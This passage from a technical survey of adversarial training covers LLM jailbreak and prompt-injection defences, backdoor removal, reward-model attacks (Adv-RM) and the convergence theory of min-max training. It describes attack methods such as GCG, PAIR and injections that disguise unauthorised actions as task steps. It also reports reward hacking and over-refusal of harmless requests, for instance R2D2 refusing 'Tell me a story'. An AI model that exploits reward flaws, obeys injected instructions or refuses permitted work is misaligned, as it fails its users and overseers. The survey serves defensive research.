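### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

The next table gives results for three small models. GCG searches for text to append to a request, while PAIR has another language model rewrite the request. Each attack was tried on 40 harmful requests. MT-Bench scores the quality of conversations out of ten, and the last column shows how many of 40 harmless requests the model answered.

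| Model and training | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25 | 40 | 8.1 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5 | 40 | 7.4 | 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 90 |
| Gemma 2B, original | 70 | 27.5 | 5.8 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5 | 15 | 4.6 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5 | 12.5 | 4.6 | 100 |
| Zephyr 7B, original | 75 | 87.5 | 7.3 | 100 |
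| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 5 | 10 | 5.5 | 99 |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 0 | 60 | 5.7 | 42.5 |

CAPO was clearly better than CAT on Phi-3-Mini, but the two were about equal on Gemma. CAPO also trained for more epochs and with a smaller ε, so the loss may not explain the whole difference. Attacking the model during training was essential, since on Gemma, IPO training without the attack lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for CAPO.

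Standard knowledge tests can hide excessive refusals because evaluators usually run them without the formatting that marks a chat. Xhonneux and colleagues added this formatting to 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The R2D2 model refused 308 questions and Zephyr with CAT refused 217. Phi-3-Mini refused 20 with CAT and two with CAPO.

The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the request was phrased more politely. Most harmful requests in its training data were blunt commands, so it had partly learned to refuse blunt phrasing. It also complied with some harmful requests when they were worded more politely.

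### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the attack deeper in the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb the activations at four evenly spaced layers, but only at the prompt's tokens. They expect perturbing deeper layers to work better because those layers represent more abstract features, so one perturbation may stand in for many different prompts.

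On Llama3-8B, combining LAT with embedding attacks lowered PAIR's success rate from 14.3% under ordinary refusal training to 3.3%, and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%. The MMLU score also fell, from 63.9% to 61.3%, and training took nine times as much computation.

They also used LAT with DPO to remove backdoors, which are hidden phrases that make a model behave harmfully. The trainer does not know the phrase, so ordinary training never activates the behaviour. The attacker perturbs the activations to minimise the DPO loss with the two answers swapped. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of h, so this is the same as maximising the original loss. The learner then minimises the original loss.

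On one of five backdoored models, answers to prompts containing the phrase had an average reward of −12.9. DPO alone raised this to −8.7, and DPO with LAT raised it to 2.7. On prompts without the phrase, the two trained models scored almost the same, 4.4 and 4.3.

### Ordinary prompts that the training misses

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) later found much less protection when they attacked several defended versions of Llama3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours. Two of them had also worked on CAT, but none on LAT. Their strongest attack uses a diffusion language model, which can start from an answer and fill in prompts likely to lead to it. The table gives percentages. XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless requests that sound harmful.

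| Training | GCG | PAIR | Generated prompts | Any of five attacks | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39 | 30 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

MixAT combines attacks on text with attacks on embeddings. All four defences made the model refuse many more harmless requests on XSTest. Sheshadri and colleagues had found almost no increase in refusals, with 99.8% of harmless requests answered, but on an easier test than XSTest.

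Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to the small set of requests used in training. Perturbations stay close to each request, but a natural rewording can be far from it. Their method, DAT, uses the diffusion model to write 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, keeps the 16 that work best, and applies CAT to them. In a separate experiment, increasing the number kept from one to 16 lowered the success rate of generated prompts from 54% to 22%.

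DAT trains on the same kind of prompts as the strongest attack in the test, so it probably looks more robust there than it is. The embedding attack still helps, though. When the model was trained on the generated prompts alone, an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded for 88% of behaviours. DAT, which also uses the embedding attack, reduced this to zero.

### Why robustness to embeddings may not carry over to text

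As in text search, a perturbed embedding usually matches no real token. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) maps each perturbed embedding back to the nearest token and finds that the token usually stays the same, even when the perturbation substantially changes the representation. Training on such perturbations therefore covers many inputs that no user can produce and leaves out others that users can, since replacing a word moves its embedding much farther and an attacker can also add words.

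Xhonneux and colleagues nevertheless report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four models, all versions of Gemma. The correlation also does not cover natural rewordings, which caused most of the failures that Hu and colleagues found.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) had less success with embeddings. They defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. They train the model to prefer an answer that follows the user's request over one that follows the hidden instructions. When they added ten free embeddings to each injection and optimised them during DPO training, simple attacks succeeded in 2.2–7.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text. But they tested the embedding-trained models only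 on fixed attacks similar to those used in the text training. The text-trained model failed in 89.1% of cases against an attack that adapted to it, so the comparison does not show which method protects better against adaptive attacks.

### Searching for text during training

Chen and colleagues then trained on attacks made of real text. For each example, a language model generates injections, the model in training responds, and a judge model scores how well each injection worked. After 240 attempts, the best injection goes into the training batch. This took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors for Llama-3.1-8B.

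SecPO also changes the DPO loss. Earlier defences computed the original model's probabilities on the injected input, where that model is easily misled. SecPO computes them on the clean input, as CAPO had done for harmful requests. This changes the size of each example's gradient but not its direction. In the earlier example, the original model favours the right answer by 15 on the clean input and the wrong one by 4 under attack. If the new model favours the right answer by 6 under attack and β = 0.1, the gradient's weight is σ(−1.0) = 0.27 with DPO and σ(0.9) = 0.71 with SecPO. SecPO therefore keeps giving more weight to the examples where the injection misled the original model most.

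The table shows how often at least one of up to 800 attempts succeeded, in per cent. Neither type of search appeared in training.

| Training | Llama, genetic search | Llama, tree search | Qwen, genetic search | Qwen, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed injections | 89.1 | 84.6 | 93.7 | 90.1 |
| DPO, optimised injections | 29.2 | 31.9 | 60.9 | 46.5 |
| SecPO, optimised injections | 12.3 | 12.2 | 13.3 | 12.5 |

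Qwen3.6-27B was trained on injections optimised against Llama, so both losses used the same data on Qwen, and the large gap between the last two rows comes from the loss alone. Average scores on six tests of ordinary usefulness hardly changed, ranging from 88.4% to 89.1% on Qwen.

On AgentDojo, a test in which agents use tools, the genetic search succeeded in 8.8% of cases against Qwen with SecPO, 11.3% against GPT-5.5 and 90.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The injections that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. These results cover only hidden instructions, not harmful requests from the user.

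### Finding answers that a reward model overrates

A reward model can receive adversarial inputs even when nobody intends harm. Developers use its scores to train a language model, which may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers. This is called reward hacking.

Bukharin and colleagues look for such mistakes in advance. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and another reward model $R_2$ scores poorly. The attacking model receives

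$$R_1(x,\hat y)-\lambda R_2(x,\hat y)\quad\text{if } R_1(x,\hat y)>T(x)$$

where T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt. Below this threshold, the attacking model receives a much lower reward. The weight λ is around 10, so that the search favours bad answers over good ones that $R_1$ merely likes more. With equal weights, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%, and without the threshold it fell to zero.

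The method exposed flaws in three leading reward models of the time. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges found the overrated answer worse in 79–100% of the pairs they checked.

Adv-RM pairs each overrated answer with an ordinary answer that scored above average, and marks the overrated one as rejected. No person labels these pairs. Adv-RM adds about 1,000 of them to the original data and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

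Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The main benefit was that language models trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. In a simulated setting, the best quality they reached was only a little higher, so Adv-RM mostly delays or prevents reward hacking. It triples the total computation and misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate.

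### Training reward models on edited answers

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, start from existing answers and edit them. If y′ is an edited version of answer y, their training adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\ R(x,y')-R(x,y)\big)^2$$

so an edit may lower the score but should not raise it. They compare this with a one-step attack on the embeddings that raises the ordinary pairwise loss. The table gives attack success and accuracy in per cent for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. In the first three attacks, up to 512 edits try to lift a rejected answer above the preferred one. In the last, success means that an irrelevant sentence raised an answer's score.

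| Training | Typos and word changes | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Irrelevant sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Embedding attack | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 | 63.3 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

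Training on embedding attacks protected only weakly against edits of real text. Training on both embedding attacks and three kinds of text edits gave the best protection overall, although plausible word swaps still nearly always succeeded. The tests allowed a large number of edits, so the models look weaker than they would against an attacker with less time. Combined training raised the average number of typos and word changes that an attack used from 98 to 276.

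Tamber and colleagues also used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model preferred answers from the version trained with a robust reward model in about 46% of comparisons, and answers from the version trained with an ordinary one in 39–43%. The rest were ties. The robust reward models also kept the language model closer to its original behaviour, which suggests that it exploited fewer flaws in them.

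## Does the training converge?

Nearly all the defences so far alternate an attack with a weight update. Whether this produces a robust model depends on three things:

1. The attack has to find a perturbation close to the worst one.
2. The weight update computed from that perturbation has to lower the worst-case loss.
3. Repeating both has to lead to a stationary point, where the gradient of the worst-case loss is close to zero. For a deep network, theory can rarely promise more, because the loss is not convex in the weights.

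### When the attack stops too early

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD's final losses on classifiers are similar from almost any starting point, and that the loss levels off after a few steps. But in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran two of AutoAttack's attacks well past the default number of steps, and for most images the best result came after the default stopping point. Even 500 steps on CIFAR-10 were sometimes too few. The two findings are compatible if the late improvements are small.

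A perturbation far from the worst one can leave the learner with nothing to learn from. Liang and colleagues give an example with one weight θ and a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The only training example has input 0 and target 0, and the attacker may replace the input with any x′ from −1 to 1:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{-1\le x'\le 1}\ \max(0,\theta x')^2$$

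At θ = 1, the worst input is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2. At the clean input, x′ = 0, the gradients with respect to the input and θ are both zero, so if PGD starts there, neither the input nor θ changes.

A random start solves this only half the time, because both gradients are also zero for every negative x′. With ten random starts, the chance that all fail is about one in a thousand. Triplets on the flat part of the hinge cause the same problem.

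In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora have the attacker maximise a reflected version of cross-entropy. With two classes, cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the correct class's score minus the wrong one's. Reflecting this curve about the origin gives −log(1 + eᶻ). At z = 5, where the model is confident and correct, the slope has size 0.007 for cross-entropy and 0.993 for the reflected loss. They prove that PGD converges when maximising the reflected loss for two-layer networks. They also bound the number of iterations for the whole training, but only for linearly separable data.

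### When the worst perturbation gives the wrong update

Danskin's theorem requires three conditions. The set of allowed perturbations must be compact (closed and bounded, for a pixel budget), the loss must be differentiable in the weights, and its gradient must vary continuously with the weights and the perturbation. If Φ(θ) is the worst-case loss, its rate of change in a direction h is then

$$\Phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta^*}\ h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

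where the maximum is over all the worst perturbations δ*. If there is only one, this gives the usual weight gradient. If several tie, a small step is sure to lower the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss at every one of them.

Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the gradient at any one of them is enough to find a step that lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof shows that a step along this gradient raises the worst-case loss, but this doesn't imply that a step in the opposite direction lowers it. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the update can raise the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

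The same thing happens in the linear regression example with an exact fit, where two opposite perturbations tie. The weights are (2, −1), the input is (1, 1), the target is 1 and the budget is 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update has these effects:

| Gradient from | Weight gradient | New weights | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | – | (2, −1) | 0.090 |
| Input (1.1, 0.9) | (0.66, 0.54) | (1.934, −1.054) | 0.175 |
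| Input (0.9, 1.1) | (−0.54, −0.66) | (2.054, −0.934) | 0.175 |
| Average of both | (0.06, −0.06) | (1.994, −0.994) | 0.089 |

Using either perturbation alone nearly doubles the worst-case loss, while using the average lowers it slightly. Latorre and colleagues' Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi) builds on this idea. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts DDi to text, explains that it computes gradients at several adversarial examples and searches for the best weighted combination.

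On CIFAR-10, DDi was more stable than PGD and improved robustness faster early in training. But PGD did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which most image models use. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this.

Exact ties are probably rare in deep networks, but near-ties are common. Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations from different random starts had similar losses but pointed in almost perpendicular directions. When the tie is not exact, a small enough step still lowers the worst-case loss, but a step of ordinary size may raise the loss at another peak.

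Successive updates may partly correct each other. After the first update in the regression example, the prediction is too low, so the next attack lowers it further and the next update raises it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains that when the loss is convex in the weights, the gradient at any worst perturbation is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. A single subgradient step can raise the loss, but with suitably shrinking step sizes the method converges to the minimum. Deep networks have no such guarantee, although Mądry and colleagues saw the training loss on attacked inputs fall steadily.

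The theorem's other conditions can fail too. ReLUs and hinges have corners where the gradient does not exist, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on one. Liang and colleagues give a version of the theorem that allows some kinds of corner, but it still requires an exact worst-case perturbation. The theorem also requires the set of allowed perturbations to be compact, which holds for pixel budgets and finite lists of word substitutions. If the attacker chooses a probability distribution over perturbations, the set of choices may not be compact, so *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) proves a separate result for that case.

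### When the attacker and the learner use different losses

Danskin's theorem also assumes that the attacker maximises the same loss that the learner minimises. Many defences break this assumption, including ACT, hardness manipulation, the average-precision method of Li and colleagues, and CAT for language models. If $\delta_A(\theta)$ is the perturbation that such an attacker chooses, and it varies smoothly with the weights, the full gradient of the learner's loss is

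$$\nabla_\theta L+\Big(\frac{d\delta_A}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta L$$

The second term is the effect of the weights on the next attack. It vanishes when the attack and the training use the same loss, but here it generally remains, and these methods leave it out. An update can therefore lower the loss on the current attacked input but raise it on the next attacked input.

Hardness manipulation is an extreme case because the attack's target can determine the training loss. If every attack reaches its target hardness H* exactly, the loss on the attacked examples is H* + m, where m is the margin, whatever the model's weights are, because the next attack cancels any improvement. If the target is set to −ℓ, where ℓ is the previous loss, the next loss is m − ℓ, so the loss stays constant only at m/2. For a margin of 0.2, that value is 0.1, which is about where the loss settled in Zhou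 and Patel's experiments. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that such a model has converged.

### How many steps min-max problems need

The worst-case loss can have a corner at its minimum, as |θ| does at zero. The gradient of |θ| has size 1 everywhere else, so it gives no sign that the minimum is near. Theorists therefore often use the gradient of a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope:

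$$\Phi_\lambda(\theta)=\min_z\Big\{\Phi(z)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|z-\theta\|^2\Big\}$$

For |θ|, the envelope's gradient is θ/λ when θ is within λ of zero, so it shrinks steadily as θ approaches the minimum. A point counts as close enough to stationary if the size of the envelope's gradient there is at most ν.

Most results assume the loss is concave in the perturbation. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) studies a method that updates the weights and the perturbation together, with much larger steps for the perturbation. With equal step sizes, the updates can cycle or diverge. The table shows how the number of gradient computations grows as ν shrinks, leaving out constants and logarithms. Sampled gradients are noisy estimates, such as those from small batches.

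| Loss as a function of the perturbation | Method | Exact gradients | Sampled gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker, smooth loss | Gradient descent | ν⁻² | ν⁻⁴ |
| Smooth, strongly concave | Two step sizes | ν⁻² | ν⁻⁴ |
| Smooth, concave | Two step sizes | ν⁻⁶ | ν⁻⁸ |
| Smooth, concave | Best known | ν⁻³ | ν⁻⁶ |
| Not smooth, strongly concave | Two step sizes | ν⁻⁶ | ν⁻⁶ |
| Not smooth, concave | Two step sizes | ν⁻⁸ | ν⁻⁸ |

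Here, a function is smooth if its gradient changes at a limited rate, and strongly concave if it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. In *An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization*, Gao and Liu (2026) obtain nearly the same ν⁻⁴ rate for the strongly concave case under a weaker smoothness condition.

Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) prove in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* that a broad class of gradient methods cannot improve on the best known rates for smooth concave problems. On the hardest such problems, halving ν multiplies the work by 8 with exact gradients and by 64 with sampled ones. Doubling the attack budget, which sets the size of the perturbation set, doubles the lower bound with exact gradients and quadruples it with sampled ones.

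### Why these rates do not cover deep networks

Even a linear model violates the concavity assumption, because its squared error, (r − w·δ)², is convex in the perturbation δ. The cross-entropy of a linear classifier is also convex in δ. This isn't a problem for linear regression, because the worst case has an exact formula and the worst-case loss is convex in the weights.

Deep networks have no such formula. Mądry and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between pairs of perturbations that PGD had found. It was lower in the middle than at either end, so it is not concave in the perturbation. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues prove in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (2019) that their training method converges if the loss is convex in the weights and strictly concave in the perturbation, but they acknowledge that deep networks do not meet these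 conditions.

Without concavity, the general problem is probably intractable. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) studies points where neither side can improve much by a small move. Such points exist if the tolerance is loose enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game. That proof needed constraints linking the two sides' choices. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) prove that the problem remains hard when each side has separate constraints, as the weights and the perturbation usually do. These results concern specially constructed functions, and the losses of real networks may be easier to optimize.

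In *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026) achieve a weaker goal. They find a point where the gradients with respect to the weights and the perturbation are both small, in about ν⁻² steps. Their main condition rules out certain flat regions near stationary perturbations.

The perturbation at such a point need not be the worst one, or even a local maximum. In their regression example, where the attacker may change the target by up to 5, one stationary point has a loss of 0, while the worst-case loss for the same model is 12.5. Most earlier guarantees avoided this problem by assuming, in effect, that every stationary perturbation is a global maximum, which is false for squared error whenever the fit is exact.

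### What each loss changes

The faster rates require smoothness, which a hinge removes. Replacing the hinge with a smooth curve restores it, but the more closely the curve follows the hinge, the faster its gradient changes at the corner. If that rate of change doubles and all else stays equal, Wu and colleagues' bounds become four times as large for exact gradients and eight times as large for sampled ones.

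Distances cause a different problem when two embeddings coincide. The gradient of a plain distance has size 1 however close the embeddings are, but is undefined when they coincide. The gradient of a squared distance is zero at that point. With squared distances, a model that gives every input the same embedding is therefore a stationary point, so training can converge to it and still fail. Classifiers can fail in a similar way. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training could produce accurate networks of the same size.

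The rates for sampled gradients also assume that a batch gives the correct gradient on average. For a plain average over random pairs, this is true without an attack but can fail once an attacker perturbs the batch. Suppose moving an image's embedding in one direction raises its loss with one partner by 0.2 and lowers its loss with another by 0.2, and moving it the opposite way does the reverse. The attacker gains nothing over both partners together, but if each batch contains only one of them, the attacker can choose the direction that raises the loss by 0.2 every time. The average batch loss under attack is therefore higher than the true worst-case loss, and averaging over more batches does not correct this. Using larger batches helps, as does defining the attack separately for each pair or triplet from the start.

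Minibatch estimates of other losses are biased even without an attack. The contrastive loss takes the logarithm of a sum over the batch. Suppose half the negatives contribute 1 to this sum and half contribute 9. The logarithm of the average over all negatives is ln 5 = 1.61, but the expected logarithm of the batch average is only 1.10 with one negative per batch and 1.35 with two. Selecting the hardest negative also makes the loss depend on batch size, because a small batch rarely contains the closest negative in the collection.

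Average precision has the same difficulty because it uses ratios of ranks. Li and colleagues' running averages reduce the bias but include values computed with earlier weights. The attacker also uses a different loss, so the min-max rates do not apply to this method.

AdAUC avoids computing the loss over pairs of examples by adding auxiliary variables, one of which it maximises along with the perturbations. If the network's scores are smooth and the added penalty γ‖x + δ‖² is large enough, the problem becomes strongly concave in all the maximised variables. The general rates of ν⁻² and ν⁻⁴ then apply to a method with two step sizes. These rates don't cover networks with ReLUs, because their scores aren't smooth.

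### Weaker attacks at the start, and robust overfitting

Finding the worst perturbation at every step does not always improve training. With the AUC loss, the growing attack of Hou and colleagues produced more robust models than the full attack did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on MNIST. Starting with a weak attack may let the network learn useful features before those features have to withstand a stronger one.

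The evidence for strengthening the attack on a schedule is weaker. ARAFT raises its perturbation budget over five epochs, but so does the plain adversarial training in the same comparison, so the results do not show whether the schedule helps. In hardness manipulation, the rising target did about as well as the best fixed one.

*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* found that adversarial training produces larger and more variable gradients than ordinary training, which slows gradient descent with momentum, the usual optimiser. It proposes limiting how much each example contributes to the batch gradient and proves a convergence rate that does not depend on the gradients' variance.

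Even when the training loss converges, robust overfitting can lower accuracy on attacked test images. Robey and colleagues tracked robustness with 20-step PGD throughout training on CIFAR-10 and saw this decline with standard adversarial training but not with their own method.

This comparison covers only classifiers trained with cross-entropy, so triplet and ranking losses may behave differently. Longer training can also improve robustness, as in the segmentation experiments of Croce and colleagues, where models with an ordinary backbone became more robust when trained for 300 epochs instead of 50. A developer can guard against robust overfitting by testing checkpoints on attacked validation data and keeping the best one, as Kira and colleagues did for place recognition.

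## Does the choice of loss change robustness on the same task?

Image classification allows a direct comparison of how losses affect robustness, because researchers have trained the same networks on the same images with many losses. Results from different tasks can't be compared this way because their metrics, such as Recall@1 and depth error in metres, measure different things. Unless stated otherwise, results in this section are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

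### Squared error instead of cross-entropy

A classifier can use squared error if its target is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The loss is then the squared distance between this vector and the predicted probabilities:

$$(1-p_y)^2+\sum_{j\neq y}p_j^2$$

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trained a ResNet-18 against ten-step PGD with several losses and three starting learning rates. Each cell gives clean accuracy in per cent, then accuracy under ten-step PGD.

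| Learning rate | Cross-entropy | Squared error | JS divergence | Distance, not squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.7 / 53.0 | 80.6 / 54.6 | 79.4 / 51.8 | 75.9 / 52.2 |
| 0.05 | 83.2 / 51.5 | 83.4 / 54.0 | 81.3 / 51.9 | 78.0 / 52.7 |
| 0.01 | 82.7 / 47.5 | 81.4 / 51.1 | 80.1 / 49.1 | 78.5 / 51.1 |

Only the loss changes within each row, so this is one of the fairest comparisons available. Squared error was more robust than cross-entropy at every learning rate, by 1.6 to 3.7 points. Squared error with a learning rate of 0.05 beat all three cross-entropy runs on both measures.

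One possible reason is that, as in segmentation, cross-entropy gives the most weight to examples that the model already gets badly wrong under attack, while squared error gives them almost none. With two classes, the gradient of squared error with respect to the difference in scores has size 4p(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct class. At p = 0.5 this is 0.5, the same as for cross-entropy, but at p = 0.01 it is 0.04, compared with 0.99. Fitting these examples may contribute to robust overfitting. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) found less robust overfitting with squared error than with cross-entropy under the same training schedule. This weighting cannot be the whole explanation, because the JS divergence also gives such examples little weight and did not improve training for segmentation.

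Pang and colleagues then tested squared error with AutoAttack, averaging five runs:

| Training | Loss | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Standard | Squared error | 82.1 | 49.4 |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.5 | 49.4 |

In standard training, robustness rises by one point, which is well above the variation between runs. With TRADES, the gain in robustness is within that variation, but clean accuracy rises by two points.

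These comparisons are slightly less controlled than the first. Each loss had its own learning rate and rule for choosing the checkpoint, which is reasonable because a shared setting could favour one of them. A bigger problem is that the TRADES penalty had a weight of 6 for both losses. The losses have different scales, so the same weight can mean a different balance between accuracy and robustness. A fair test would vary the weight for both losses and compare the resulting trade-off curves. Changing the loss also changes the training attack, so none of these results separates the effect of squared error on the attack from its effect on how the model learns.

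*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) reports a larger effect. It changes only the loss, and gives each class a target at a corner of a regular simplex, so all the targets are equally far apart. With a ResNet-18 and PGD training, robust accuracy rose by about three points, and clean accuracy also rose.

### Should the target move with the input?

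In regression, the correct answer at an attacked input x′ may be f(x) or f(x′), depending on what the perturbation represents. Pang and colleagues raise the same question for class probabilities. Suppose people call an image a cat 90% of the time and a slightly blurred version a cat 70% of the time. "Cat" is the right label for both, but standard adversarial training pushes the model's probability for the blurred version towards the target for the clear one rather than towards 70%.

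Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), moves the target along with the input. Write π(x) for the true class probabilities, p(x) for the model's and D for a distance between them:

$$R=\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}D\big(\pi(x),p(x')\big),\qquad R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}D\big(\pi(x'),p(x')\big)$$

A model that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero, but its standard robust loss R is above zero wherever those probabilities vary within the perturbation budget. When robustness is defined by SCORE, it no longer conflicts with accuracy, given unlimited data.

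Nobody knows the true probabilities at a perturbed image, and estimates of their gradient turned out to be too noisy for training. Pang and colleagues therefore use the triangle inequality to bound SCORE by the standard loss:

$$|R-C|\ \le\ R_{\text{SCORE}}\ \le\ R+C$$

Here C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. In a one-dimensional example, C is about 0.12. Lowering R from 0.50 to 0.12 lowers the upper limit on SCORE from 0.62 to 0.24, but lowering R further, to 0.04, raises the lower limit to 0.08. When they trained a small network on this example, SCORE started to rise once R fell below about 0.12. They suggest that robust overfitting has the same cause, but they don't call the explanation conclusive.

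The experiments provide little evidence about the new target, however, because they use ordinary adversarial training with squared error and keep the original labels fixed in both training and testing. The paper's stated reason for replacing KL divergence is that it does not satisfy the triangle inequality, but the paper also derives a similar bound for KL in another way. The theory therefore does not explain why squared error should do better than cross-entropy.

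In the results on larger networks, other training settings changed along with the loss. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with squared error, a TRADES weight of 3 and a million added generated images reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 61.0% under AutoAttack. An earlier model with KL divergence reached 86.0% and 60.7%, but it trained for twice as many epochs with batches twice as large. With a weight of 6, squared error gave 86.6% and 60.8%, so most of the clean gain came from lowering the weight. The comparison doesn't include a KL model with a weight of 3.

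Model size and training data affected robustness more than the loss did. At a weight of 4, switching to a WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy from 61.5% to 63.7%, and another group reached 66.1% with the same architecture and 100 million generated images. The best classifier in Bunzel's 2026 survey reached 75.3%, so a one-point gain at 50% may not carry over to it.

### Fixed centres for the classes

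The Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss, which Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, propose, applies squared error to the network's features instead of its probabilities. Each class y has a fixed centre $\mu_y$, and the loss on an image with feature vector z is

$$L_{\text{MMC}}=\tfrac12\|z-\mu_y\|_2^2$$

The classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. All centres have length 10 and point as far apart as possible, which for ten classes again means the corners of a regular simplex. Because the centres are fixed during training, collapsing the features to a single point would produce a large loss. The design is meant to cluster images of each class around their centre, so that each image has many similar training examples nearby.

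Without adversarial training, a ResNet-32 trained with the MMC loss had 92.7% clean accuracy and 24.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while one trained with cross-entropy had 92.9% and 3.6%. With adversarial training, the MMC model had 81.8% clean accuracy and 55.0% under PGD, and the cross-entropy model had 80.9% and 53.9%.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined the version without adversarial training in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The correct class typically scored near 0 and the others near −200. With a gap this large, the correct class's probability rounds to 1, which masks the gradient of cross-entropy. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Replacing cross-entropy with $\|z-\mu_j\|_2^2$, which the attack minimises to move the features towards each wrong centre in turn, reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

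Pang and colleagues had also tried attacks based on the MMC loss. One moved the features away from the correct centre, which can raise the loss without causing an error. Suppose the correct centre is at 10 on a line, a wrong centre is at −10, and an attacker can move a feature from 10 to either −1 or 25. The losses are 60.5 and 112.5, so the attacker picks 25, which is still classified correctly, even though −1 would have caused an error. Another attack moved the features towards a target class, but one wrong class may be out of reach while another is close. Trying every wrong class as the target avoids both problems.

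### Adding a triplet loss to a classifier

A triplet loss can also supplement cross-entropy. In Triplet Loss Adversarial training (TLA), the method of Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, one training step works as follows:

1. Perturb an image with PGD to raise its cross-entropy alone. The attack ignores the triplet loss, because including it would cost too much computation.
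2. Use the attacked image as the anchor and a clean image of the same class as the positive. The negative is the clean image from another class that is nearest to the anchor in a random batch.
3. Update the weights on the attacked image's cross-entropy plus a weighted triplet loss. The triplet loss compares the angles between feature vectors in the layer before the class scores. A small extra term keeps these vectors short.

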